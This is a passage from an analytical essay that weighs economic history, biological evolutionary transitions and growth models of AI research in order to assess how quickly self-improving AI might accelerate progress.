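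Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay later growth. Using estimates of world product since 10,000 BC, he found B to be 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives figures that correspond to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the last took 19 years, the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date for this explosion is earlier, 2047, which means his fitted curve has the economy growing faster today than it actually is. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman points out that infinite output would conflict with the laws of physics. He suggests treating the result as a sign that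 growth could rise a great deal, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could collapse.

Forecasts of this type have a poor record on dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. The best-fitting curve of this kind in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004.

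On this reading, AI would restore an old trend rather than break from history. The farming and industrial revolutions are small bends in one long curve, and the period that needs explaining is the last two centuries, when output per person in the United States grew at a steady 1.7% a year. One possible explanation is that richer societies stopped having more children, so higher output no longer led to more people. A commenter on *1960*, an essay that popularized the accelerating curve, observed that AI systems can copy themselves, so population would no longer be the constraint.

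The accelerating curve is also a less abrupt forecast than Hanson's modes. Its successive doublings take 13, 9 and 6 years, whereas in Hanson's forecast the doubling time falls from about 15 years to weeks within a few years.

It is hard to say which model fits better. Hanson reported an average error of 10% for the accelerating curve, far higher than for his own models, but his models have eight adjustable numbers and the curve has three. In the comments under a 2020 forum post on the same dispute, Roodman objected that most of this literature, including Hanson's paper, never specifies how errors arise, so "fits better" has no clear meaning. He also reported that his own model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, which is some evidence that growth comes in bursts. He was open to that view but did not think it made extreme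 growth less likely. He pointed out that Hanson's series also leads to a singularity if it continues, because each transition would arrive sooner than the last and bring still faster growth.

### How reliable the ancient numbers are

Both readings depend on growth rates from periods that left no economic statistics. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the forum post where Roodman commented, Ben Garfinkel examined where the numbers come from. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeologists' estimates based on radiocarbon dates and found little sign that growth had steadily accelerated before modern times. A single jump in growth around the industrial revolution explained the data at least as well as steady acceleration did.

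DeLong is no more confident about such figures. He introduced a table of them to his graduate students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" (DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*).

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's post, showed in the comments that the evidence for accelerating growth during the farming era depends heavily on the estimate of output in AD 1. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have produced a 13,000-fold increase by AD 1. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point during the farming era. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a much more plausible hundredfold increase before AD 1, and the evidence of acceleration largely disappears. Christiano accepted that the AD 1 figure could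 easily be wrong by that much.

He did not think this favored a series of separate growth modes. He argued that the belief that farming and industry were sudden breaks comes from the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel distrusted, and that growth since 1500, for which the data are better, looks more like continuous acceleration than a switch between two steady rates. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like the sum of two exponentials, and that the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize distorted growth in that period. Among the alternatives to an accelerating curve, he thought the most likely was that growth in each earlier era had been irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling. But he did not think a sudden transition was necessarily much more plausible than a noisy accelerating curve.

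Hanson's finding of large speed-ups can hold even if his population estimates are far off. If there were a hundred thousand people two million years ago instead of ten thousand, the doubling time for hunting would rise from about 230,000 to 380,000 years. The speed-up from hunting to farming would then be about 410 times instead of 250, and the shortest forecast in the table would fall from 1.3 weeks to 0.8. The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful. For almost all of the hunting era, it rests on two data points and a genetic study that could not rule out exponential growth, which is much weaker evidence than detecting it. Hanson called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

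If Garfinkel is right, the record contains one well-documented acceleration and no reliable pattern. A growth explosion caused by AI would then break with the past in that nobody could have predicted it from earlier growth rates. But the lack of a pattern is not evidence that AI will have modest effects. Christiano thought history supported only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth would soon accelerate, but he considered even this an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble recent decades.

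### Recent work on modern growth

Economists also disagree about the shape of growth in the centuries with good data. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital do not explain, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts fit it too.

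Philippon's main finding counts against extending an accelerating curve through the present. It counts less against Hanson's forecast, because Philippon also finds occasional jumps in the size of the yearly gains, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. However, a series of transitions based on those dates would produce a very different forecast from Hanson's. Such forecasts depend heavily on which events are counted as transitions, as Yudkowsky complained in 2008.

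Roodman's case for acceleration relies partly on the theoretical argument that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes it. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, agrees that existing theories usually need an implausibly exact balance of effects to produce steady growth. He instead proposes a model in which the number of new goods introduced each year stays constant. If the model succeeds, the steady growth of the last two centuries is easier to explain, and there is less reason to see it as a temporary departure from an accelerating trend.

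None of these studies covers an economy in which machines do the research. A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found no sign that growth per person in the leading economies had sped up since 1900. It still concluded, based on economic models of what AI would do, that advanced AI could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year.

### Engines, mines and other feedback loops

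The industrial revolution had feedback loops that are a natural test for claims about self-improving AI. From 1712, Thomas Newcomen's steam engines burned coal to pump water out of coal mines. Drier mines yielded cheaper coal, which made it cheaper to run more engines. But the British economy did not enter runaway growth, even within a century.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose pumping accounts for a fifth of the cost of coal, and coal for half the cost of pumping. A better engine that makes pumping 10% cheaper lowers the price of coal by 2%, which makes pumping a further 1% cheaper, then 0.1%, and so on, for a total saving of about 11%. Each round has a tenth of the effect of the last, so the process dies out unless someone designs another engine, work that was done entirely by people.

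The comparison with the engine and the mine is a poor test of the claim that AI could improve its own ability to do research, because each supplied only part of what the other needed and neither invented anything. It fits the physical side of an AI takeoff better. An AI company that uses its systems to cut the cost of electricity or chip-making is in much the same position as the mine owner, because each saving affects only part of the company's costs.

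The loop was also slow to affect growth. Garfinkel, in the discussion under his post, noted that coal had little effect on overall growth until the nineteenth century. He summarized the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and a self-sustaining cycle of innovation began only after that. A feedback loop can therefore exist for a hundred years before conditions allow it to change the growth rate, which is a reason not to infer much from AI's current help with some AI research.

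The industrial revolution was "no explosion" only by modern standards, however. Its many feedback loops together cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 900 years to about 15. That forecast would have sounded as absurd to a farmer in 1500 as a doubling time of weeks sounds now. Growth then settled at a new, much higher rate instead of accelerating endlessly. This supports Hanson's expectation of another steady growth mode more than it supports gradual change or an unlimited explosion.

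Computing is a more recent example. Hanson noted in 2000 that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, while the whole economy still took about 15 years to double. In his view, sectors that grow much faster than the economy nearly always slow down as its size begins to limit them, and a sector very rarely reshapes the economy so that total growth rises to match. He also raised the objection that machines have been helping and replacing workers for centuries without setting off the growth he forecast. He answered that machines have so far made the remaining human tasks more valuable, so human time still limits growth, and that this would change only when machines could do nearly all of those tasks.

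Christiano described how such a change might start, with an automated part of the economy doubling every one to two years. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Only people watching that sector, rather than the whole economy, would see the acceleration coming for several years.

### Who gained from earlier transitions

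The economic record also bears on whether one project could pull far ahead. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that the advantage of going first has shrunk with each transition. For example, Britain, where industry began, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He pointed to how easily know-how spreads between human groups, and to the growing dependence of economies on one another, which makes it harder for a small group to displace the rest. He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition.

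These trends rest on even fewer cases than the growth rates, and they depend on innovations being easy to copy. A commenter replied that rivals could inspect and copy a farm or a factory, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. Hanson's argument is weakest if the leading AI project can keep its methods secret for several doublings of its abilities. If the economy were doubling every month, several doublings would take less than a year.

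## The biological record of earlier changes of medium

Farming and industry did not change the human brain, so economic history has no example of a search process moving to a new medium. The history of life has several. If one of those moves also changed the process of improvement itself, AI would not be the first case of both changes happening together, and the argument that AI breaks with all of history would need a narrower basis.

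### Major transitions

The standard account of these events is *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They argued that some lineages became more complex through a few changes in how organisms store information and pass it on. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* lists the book's transitions as those from separate replicators (things that copy themselves) to chromosomes, from RNA to DNA, from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, from asexual to sexual reproduction, from single cells to animals, plants and fungi, from individuals to colonies, and from primate societies to human ones. In most of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live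 alone.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list of major transitions and described two strands in it, new kinds of inheritance and new kinds of individual. He removed sex because a mating pair does not become part of a larger organism, pairs do not give rise to pairs, and sex seems to have arisen together with cells with a nucleus. He left open whether removing it would prove right.

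That decision matters here because sex is one of the clearest changes to how natural selection works, so a list that omits it is not a list of changes to the improving process. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* similarly calls the major transitions a mixed collection, because the genetic code and human language changed how information is passed on without creating a new kind of individual. Counting major transitions therefore can't settle whether a new medium and a new improver have ever arrived together.

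### From the first replicators to writing

Before the first replicator, improvements did not accumulate. A star that burned for longer did not make the next star burn for longer. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky supposes that a self-copying molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident. If it then made ten billion copies, the chance of finding one rose to one in 10²⁰. He thinks the copying errors mattered far more, because a few produced better replicators, whose copies also contained errors. So a medium for storing designs and a process for improving them began together. Nobody knows how this happened or how quickly. The first replicator may have been a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) or a network of molecules that helped one another to form. Hanson thinks it more likely than not that life began before the Earth formed, in which case the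 oldest rocks on Earth can't date its origin.

RNA can store genes and also catalyze chemical reactions, as proteins do now. Szathmáry finds ample evidence for an early "RNA world" in which RNA did both, though as of 2015 nobody had made an RNA molecule that could copy RNA sequences in general. The two jobs conflict because a larger chemical alphabet makes RNA a better catalyst but harder to copy accurately. Dividing the jobs between DNA and proteins removed the conflict. Szathmáry reasons that there must have been an intermediate period when RNA still did part of the work and the first short proteins did the rest.

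The more accurately genes are copied, the more genetic information natural selection can preserve. If each letter has a 1% chance of being wrong, a gene of 100 letters is copied perfectly 37% of the time, but a set of genes 1,000 letters long is copied perfectly only about once in 23,000 attempts. With one error per million letters, the longer set is copied perfectly 99.9% of the time. A better storage medium let the same cycle of mutation and selection build much larger designs. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky counted DNA as a change to the process that produces improvements, though he remarked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

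Cells kept the existing medium but held genes and the products of their chemistry together, so that they survived or died together. Among loose molecules, a parasite that copies itself quickly and contributes nothing can crowd out the useful ones. Inside a cell, the parasite harms its own host, so cells with fewer parasites leave more descendants. The cell thus became a new unit for selection to act on. Yudkowsky thought it a matter of taste whether this counts as a change in the improving process. *Evolutionary Connectionism* treats it more definitely as one, describing evolution as having "repeatedly reinvented itself" by creating new units of this kind. On that reading, the improving process has been much less constant than the idea of a protected level suggests.

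Sexual reproduction kept DNA as the medium of inheritance but changed how evolution searches for useful combinations of genes. Suppose two helpful mutations appear in different members of a population. Without gene exchange, one family line has to acquire both mutations on its own. Sexual reproduction can combine them within a few generations. Faster evolution in the future cannot explain why sex first evolved, however, because a trait's benefits have to offset its drawbacks almost at once. Biologists still debate how sex originated.

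Brains introduced a new medium and a new search process at the same time. An animal stores what it learns in the connections between its neurons, and it finds better behavior within a lifetime instead of over many generations. But the learning disappears when the animal dies. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky points out that a beaver can't work out how to build a hive, nor a bee a dam. Both skills came from natural selection. For hundreds of millions of years, brains produced few new designs of their own.

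Language let people build on what others had learned, and human thought replaced natural selection as the main source of new designs. With writing, people could store part of this knowledge on clay and paper, but they still did the thinking with the same brains.

| Change | What stored the information | What did the searching | What changed | Speed and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replicators | Nothing before; then the replicator's own structure | Nothing before; then natural selection | Both began | Speed unknown; no fossils and no agreed chemistry |
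| RNA to DNA and proteins | RNA, then DNA | Natural selection | The medium, which let selection preserve more | Speed unknown; good evidence for an RNA stage, little for the steps |
| Cells | The same genes, now in one package | Natural selection among whole cells | The search, in part | Speed unknown; mostly models and laboratory chemistry |
| Sex | DNA | Natural selection with mixing of genes | The search | Speed unknown; strong evidence of a very early origin, weak evidence for the date |
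| Brains | Genes, plus neural connections that die with the animal | Natural selection, plus learning within a lifetime | Both, but learning did not accumulate | Hundreds of millions of years; good evidence from fossils and living animals |
| Language | Human memory, passed on by speech | Human thought | Both | Speed unknown; speech leaves no fossils, so the date is very uncertain |
| Writing | Clay, paper and other surfaces | Human thought | The medium | Thousands of years to reach most people; secure evidence, since early texts survive |

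A new medium and a new search process have therefore arrived together at least three times, if brains count, so this combination alone would not make self-improving AI different from everything before it. But none of the seven changes produced a process that deliberately and repeatedly redesigned itself. DNA and sex evolved without deliberate design, and each changed the search once. People with language did not redesign their brains. Self-improving AI could still differ by redesigning itself deliberately and repeatedly, which is the part of the argument that Yudkowsky always stressed.

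Language is the closest precedent, and it gives little reason to expect rapid change in calendar time. People had language well before they had farms. Even so, growth in Hanson's hunting era was far faster than the earlier growth of animal brains but much too slow for anyone to notice.

### Genetic takeover

The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed a more complete change of medium. He suggested that the first genes were patterns of defects in clay crystals, rather than RNA, and that the crystals copied these patterns as they grew. In his account, organic molecules first spread because they helped the clay to survive or grow. Some of these molecules later became able to copy themselves, did so better than the clay, and made it unnecessary. He called this process genetic takeover.

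Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applied the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). Human culture carries much information that our genes do not, but it still needs people to maintain it and pass it on, much as the organic molecules once needed the clay. Moravec argued that once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, they could carry the culture forward without us.

The analogy describes how an old system can build its own replacement without intending to. It is weak evidence, because nobody has shown a clay evolving in this way, and biologists generally treat the clay stage as speculative. It also fits a change of medium better than a change in the improving process. In Cairns-Smith's story, natural selection remains the improving process throughout, first among crystals and then among molecules. Moravec's machines would also replace that process, and the clay story provides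 no precedent for that step.

Better-documented transitions did not end in full replacement. RNA still carries messages in every cell and forms the working core of the machinery that makes proteins. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms of life persist alongside more complex ones after a transition, as bacteria have for billions of years. This is mildly reassuring about whether AI would replace people, but bacteria survive partly because they can live in places and on foods that larger organisms can't use, and their survival doesn't show whether people would have a similar niche.

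### Hanson's test

Yudkowsky claimed that everything went faster after each rare change to the process that produces improvements. Hanson reasoned that, if so, the largest speed-ups should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells and sex in biology and with writing and science in human history. All other innovations should matter much less.

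Hanson compared Yudkowsky's ranking with a list of the main events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.1 billion and animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five belonged to the second group and none to the first. He acknowledged that the data were too poor to show a close match, and concluded only that they did not strongly support the ranking.

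He thought the better data for the human period were evidence against it. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry brought speed-ups of similar size, but if it were right, the first should have been by far the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without much effect, so he guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

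Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought of farming when he listed major innovations. He argued that language and planning led people to sow seeds, farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, their surplus supported cities, and city dwellers invented writing. He thus agreed with Hanson that writing did not cause farming. If he is right, one of the largest accelerations on record also did not come from a change to the improving process.

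The fossil half of the test is weaker than Hanson's cautious wording suggests. Natural selection began before there were cells to fossilize, so its start could not have appeared on the list. The date for sex is also doubtful. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that the last common ancestor of all living organisms with nucleated cells already reproduced sexually. The 700 million years between the third and fourth events on Hanson's list may therefore reflect when traces of sex happened to survive.

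Mills and colleagues also question what such dates measure. In the "hard-steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable life because evolution first had to pass through one or more very improbable steps. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that each step may have become likely once the Earth's surface could support it. If animals had to wait for more oxygen, for example, the date of the first animals reflects changes in the atmosphere and is very little evidence of how fast evolution was searching. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. But while it remains possible, the gaps between fossil dates can't confirm Yudkowsky's ranking or count heavily against it.

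### Whether the record could refute Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Hanson had measured growth in numbers rather than the speed of evolution's search for better designs. He imagined a new breed of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It replaces the old breed, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the same meat feeds about 9% fewer wolves, so the population falls even though the design has improved. He also imagined someone replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of living things would drop, but the search would have advanced by billions of years.

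These examples are convincing about biology, but they leave open what to measure instead. Yudkowsky suggested measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, and how much genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations. He expected sex to have improved both. He also guessed that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit, and said a laboratory could test this. If so, going from a thousand organisms to a million would only double the speed, and going from a million to a billion would add the same amount again.

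So his theory makes testable predictions. If breeding experiments showed that sexual populations adapt no faster than asexual ones under any conditions, his account of sex would be wrong. But Hanson could accept all these predictions without changing his mind about AI, because they concern how natural selection responds to mating and population size, not what happens when a search process repeatedly rewrites itself.

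Yudkowsky also stopped tying visible accelerations to changes in the improving process. He wrote that ordinary innovations can be small or huge, and that growth can speed up exponentially without any change in that process. This made his account more realistic, but it also meant that no pattern of accelerations in the record could count against it. In a later LessWrong discussion of Hanson's post *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a commenter added that deeper changes should take longer to show. That is plausible: if a change makes the rate of discovery rise by 1% a year, the rate takes about 70 years to double, so nobody would see a sharp bend at the start. But allowing delays of any length would make the theory even harder to refute.

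Hanson saw the problem with this retreat. If past changes to the improving process had no clear relation to past speed-ups, he asked, why expect a future one to cause a speed-up? Yudkowsky's best answer is that evolution lacks foresight. It keeps a change only if it helps within a generation or two, so it misses improvements to its own workings that would help only later. Engineers can plan for those later benefits. Such changes might then be rare in the fossil record even if they are very powerful. The argument explains why the evidence is missing, but it isn't evidence that such changes are powerful, since they would also be rare if they seldom helped much.

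When Hanson pressed him on how he could be confident without data, Yudkowsky said that he put only light stress on his theory, using it for easy questions such as whether fossil rabbits should turn up in Precambrian rocks, which predate complex animals. He also counted as easy the question of whether returns to self-improvement would fall in the narrow range that permits a slow takeoff. The two questions are not comparable, because any version of evolutionary theory rules out Precambrian rabbits, while the answer about takeoff depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much search a given amount of computing allows. Yudkowsky listed both among the unknowns in his theory.

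This also limits his comparison of self-improving AI with the dawn of life. He meant it only as a statement about size and said he was not extrapolating from it. He could not have based a forecast on it anyway, because the dawn of life has no reliable date or measured speed. Life also began where there had been no search at all, whereas AI arrives in a world where people are already searching hard.

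### AI as an evolutionary transition

Biologists have asked whether AI could be part of a new major evolutionary transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and transmitted from those that also produce a new unit of selection. Digital technology arguably already qualifies as a transition of the first kind. For the second, humans and machines would have to become so dependent on each other that selection acted on the combination. A self-improving AI that did not depend on humans would not meet this stricter standard, however fast it grew, so this biological sense of a difference in kind is of little help in forecasting a takeoff.

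A more useful comparison matches three ways AI could improve itself with three processes in human evolution. It appears in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere on how AI might progress from roughly human ability to something more capable than large organizations of people.

| Mechanism | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
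| Genetic | Changes in DNA | Changes to the code, the learning method or the hardware |
| Memetic (cultural) | Books, tools, teaching | Papers, proofs, software and other outputs that later systems reuse |
| Cooperative | Division of labor | Specialized systems whose savings pay for more systems |

Genetic change is slow in humans, so recent human progress has come mostly from culture, and secondarily from cooperation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier physics text available. AI systems, by contrast, can alter their "genes" quickly and precisely, so genetic change could matter much more for them than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

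This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about redesign, but the human column partly supports Hanson. Every acceleration in the economic record came from culture and cooperation while genes hardly changed. AI could therefore cause another acceleration through culture and cooperation, without redesigning itself. The mapping gives no estimate of how much self-redesign, the AI counterpart of genetic change, would add.

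The line between genes and culture is also less firm in AI. Reading a library does not give a person's children better brains, but developers can train a new AI system on the outputs of an older one, so what began as culture becomes part of the new system's machinery. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning repeatedly from its own games while its basic design stayed fixed. Nothing in the biological table works quite like this kind of training, which is a better candidate for something new than the move to silicon.

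How precisely anyone can edit an AI is open to dispute. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that neural networks have no separable parts that an engineer can understand and modify, and that they lose old skills when trained only on new tasks. Developers can avoid much of that loss by mixing in old training data, which Erden regards as a stopgap. The point about editing is harder to answer, because most of a network's ability lies in the numbers it learns in training. Changing the training code is rather like changing a genome, because one still has to train the network, or raise the organism, to find out what the change did.

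Natural selection always had a test of success, since organisms either left descendants or did not. A system that redesigns itself needs some other way to tell better versions from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues consider this need one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, because the process could stall or go wrong if evaluation methods improve more slowly than the systems they are used to test.

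## Growth models of self-improving research

Neither economic history nor biology has a clear case of a process that repeatedly redesigns itself, so economists have studied the question with models of research. In these models, people or machines put in effort, and technology improves by an amount that depends on how hard the next idea is to find. Yudkowsky's bond paid the same interest forever, but in these models ideas usually get harder to find, and the mathematics shows how quickly that must happen to prevent an explosion.

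### The growth equation

The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research organization that studies trends in AI, applies it to software:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it does with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the general pace.

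The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, the same doubling raises the growth rate by only about 50%, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.7, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 38% unless effort rises. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

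If research effort doubles, growth speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. S can then double λ/β times before the rising difficulty cancels the speedup. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research.

The change of substrate and the redesign of the mind enter the equation in different places. If AI systems do all the research, effort equals the amount of hardware, c, multiplied by the work that each unit of hardware does, which is S. Silicon contributes c, since the owner can add researchers by buying computers. Redesign contributes S, since better software means more or better researchers, who then write better software. This is the curve that Yudkowsky described as folding in on itself. Putting c × S in place of E gives:

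growth rate of S = θ × c^λ × S^(λ−β)

With fixed hardware, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. The equation then has the same form as Roodman's accelerating curve for world output, with λ − β in place of his B.

The cases below all set λ to 1. The values of β are illustrations, but everything else in the table follows from the equation.

| Researchers | Hardware | β | Length of each doubling of S | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
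|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of people | Not a factor | 0.7 | 1.62 times the last | 79 years |
| AI systems | Fixed | 0.7 | 0.81 times the last | 8 weeks |
| AI systems | Fixed | 1.3 | 1.23 times the last | 6.5 years |
| AI systems | Doubles every year | 1.3 | Settles at a constant length | Close to 3.6 months |

A fixed human workforce eventually makes very slow progress, so a company that relies on people has to keep hiring. If β is 0.7, AI researchers on fixed hardware speed up, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over five years, though physical limits would end the process before then. If β is 1.3, the AI researchers slow down too, but less than people would. Each doubling would take people about 2.5 times as long as the last.

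If the hardware also grows, the slowdown stops. Each doubling of hardware supports λ/(β − λ) doublings of software, which is 3.3 when β is 1.3. If hardware doubles every year, software therefore doubles every 3.6 months. With a human workforce that doubled every year, software would eventually double every 15.6 months. Software growth is more than four times as fast with AI researchers, but it is still exponential at a steady rate.

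So in this model, replacing human researchers with AI whose software stays fixed does not change the type of growth, as long as hardware growth is set outside the model. Letting the AI also redesign its software changes the type of growth if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the two changes together only raise the growth rate, though the new rate can be so high that people living through it would hardly care about the distinction. With β at 1.05 and r at 0.95, hardware that doubled every year would bring twenty doublings of software a year, a millionfold gain, at a steady pace.

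"Redesign" also has a broad meaning here. S rises if each mind becomes cleverer, but it rises just as much if the same mind needs less computing power to run. Engineers who only made a brain emulation's code more efficient would create the same feedback loop without changing the mind's design, until they could find no further efficiency gains.

### Estimates of r

The best data that Epoch AI found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and the researchers converted these improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in eight chance that r is above 1. The number of tests is an imperfect measure of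 effort, though, because tests use computing time as well as human thought.

For four other kinds of software, including computer vision and programs that solve logical puzzles, each estimate of r could only compare a single average rate of progress with the number of researchers publishing on the subject. The median estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Some measured how efficiently a program learns, but the equation requires a measure of how efficiently the finished program runs. For the whole American economy, an earlier study had found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the work. Returns to research seem to be much higher in software than in most other areas.

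Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems do all of the research. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the median value of r, the measure of these returns, at 1.2. They began with an estimate from computer vision and adjusted it five times.

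| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the training efficiency of computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each larger scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
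| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first number comes from data, but most of the others come from judgment. To get from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a value they chose between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the same adjustments would have ended at about 1.0, right on the threshold, and with 2.5 they would have ended at about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that r is above 1, though that percentage expresses their uncertainty rather than a measured frequency.

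They also had to express every gain in ability as a number of extra copies. Software "doubles" when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers, or when the AI improves enough to speed up research by the same amount. Yudkowsky would object that no number of chimpanzees is equivalent to a human. If the same is true of minds above the human level, the conversion fails for the most interesting cases.

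Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also assumed that software could improve by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. With computing power held constant, they found about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in a single year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They thought thirty years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm change, which the model leaves out.

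Self-improvement in the strict sense contributes less to this forecast than its title suggests. Under the forecast's median assumptions, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is very mild at first and later reverses. Most of the effect comes from the initial jump in the rate of software progress. The forecast attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so one year at eight times the recent software rate amounts to four years of total progress, even with no further acceleration. If the jump were only twofold, one year would produce about one year of total progress.

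### Scarce computing power

AI researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments on computers. If a company suddenly had 900 times as much research labor but the same number of computers, each researcher would have very little computing power. Whether this would block the self-improvement loop depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Davidson and Houlden assume that research labor can substitute moderately well for computing power. In their formula, thinking 30 times faster speeds up software progress 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up another 2.8 times, for a total of about 15. The formula accounts for scarce computing power, since 900 times the labor speeds up progress only about 15 times, but it assumes that more labor always helps.

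The answer is very different if research effort is instead 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is labor and C is computing power, both equal to 1 today. This formula makes thought and experiments equally important at the start. If C stays at 1, 900 times the labor almost doubles research effort, and infinite labor would exactly double it. Once effort stops rising, the AI researchers are in the same position as a human workforce of fixed size, and with β at 0.7 each doubling takes 1.62 times as long as the last. An r above 1, estimated from years when computing power was growing, would not prevent this slowdown.

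Some evidence suggests that experiments are essential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

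On the other side, Davidson and Houlden point out that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training of a leading AI system. Those training runs have grown along with the supply of computers, so companies cannot run more such experiments than before, yet software has kept improving. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small tests. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development, researchers guessed that they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of their computing power. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a thousandth of today's computing power would still work at about a fifth of today's speed. Nobody has worked under such conditions, so the dispute is about whether the pattern would hold that far.

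Better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If so, fixed hardware could run more experiments as S grew, which would ease the bottleneck. Epoch AI considers it possible that the compute needed per experiment would not fall much, in which case the simple equation overstates the chance of an explosion.

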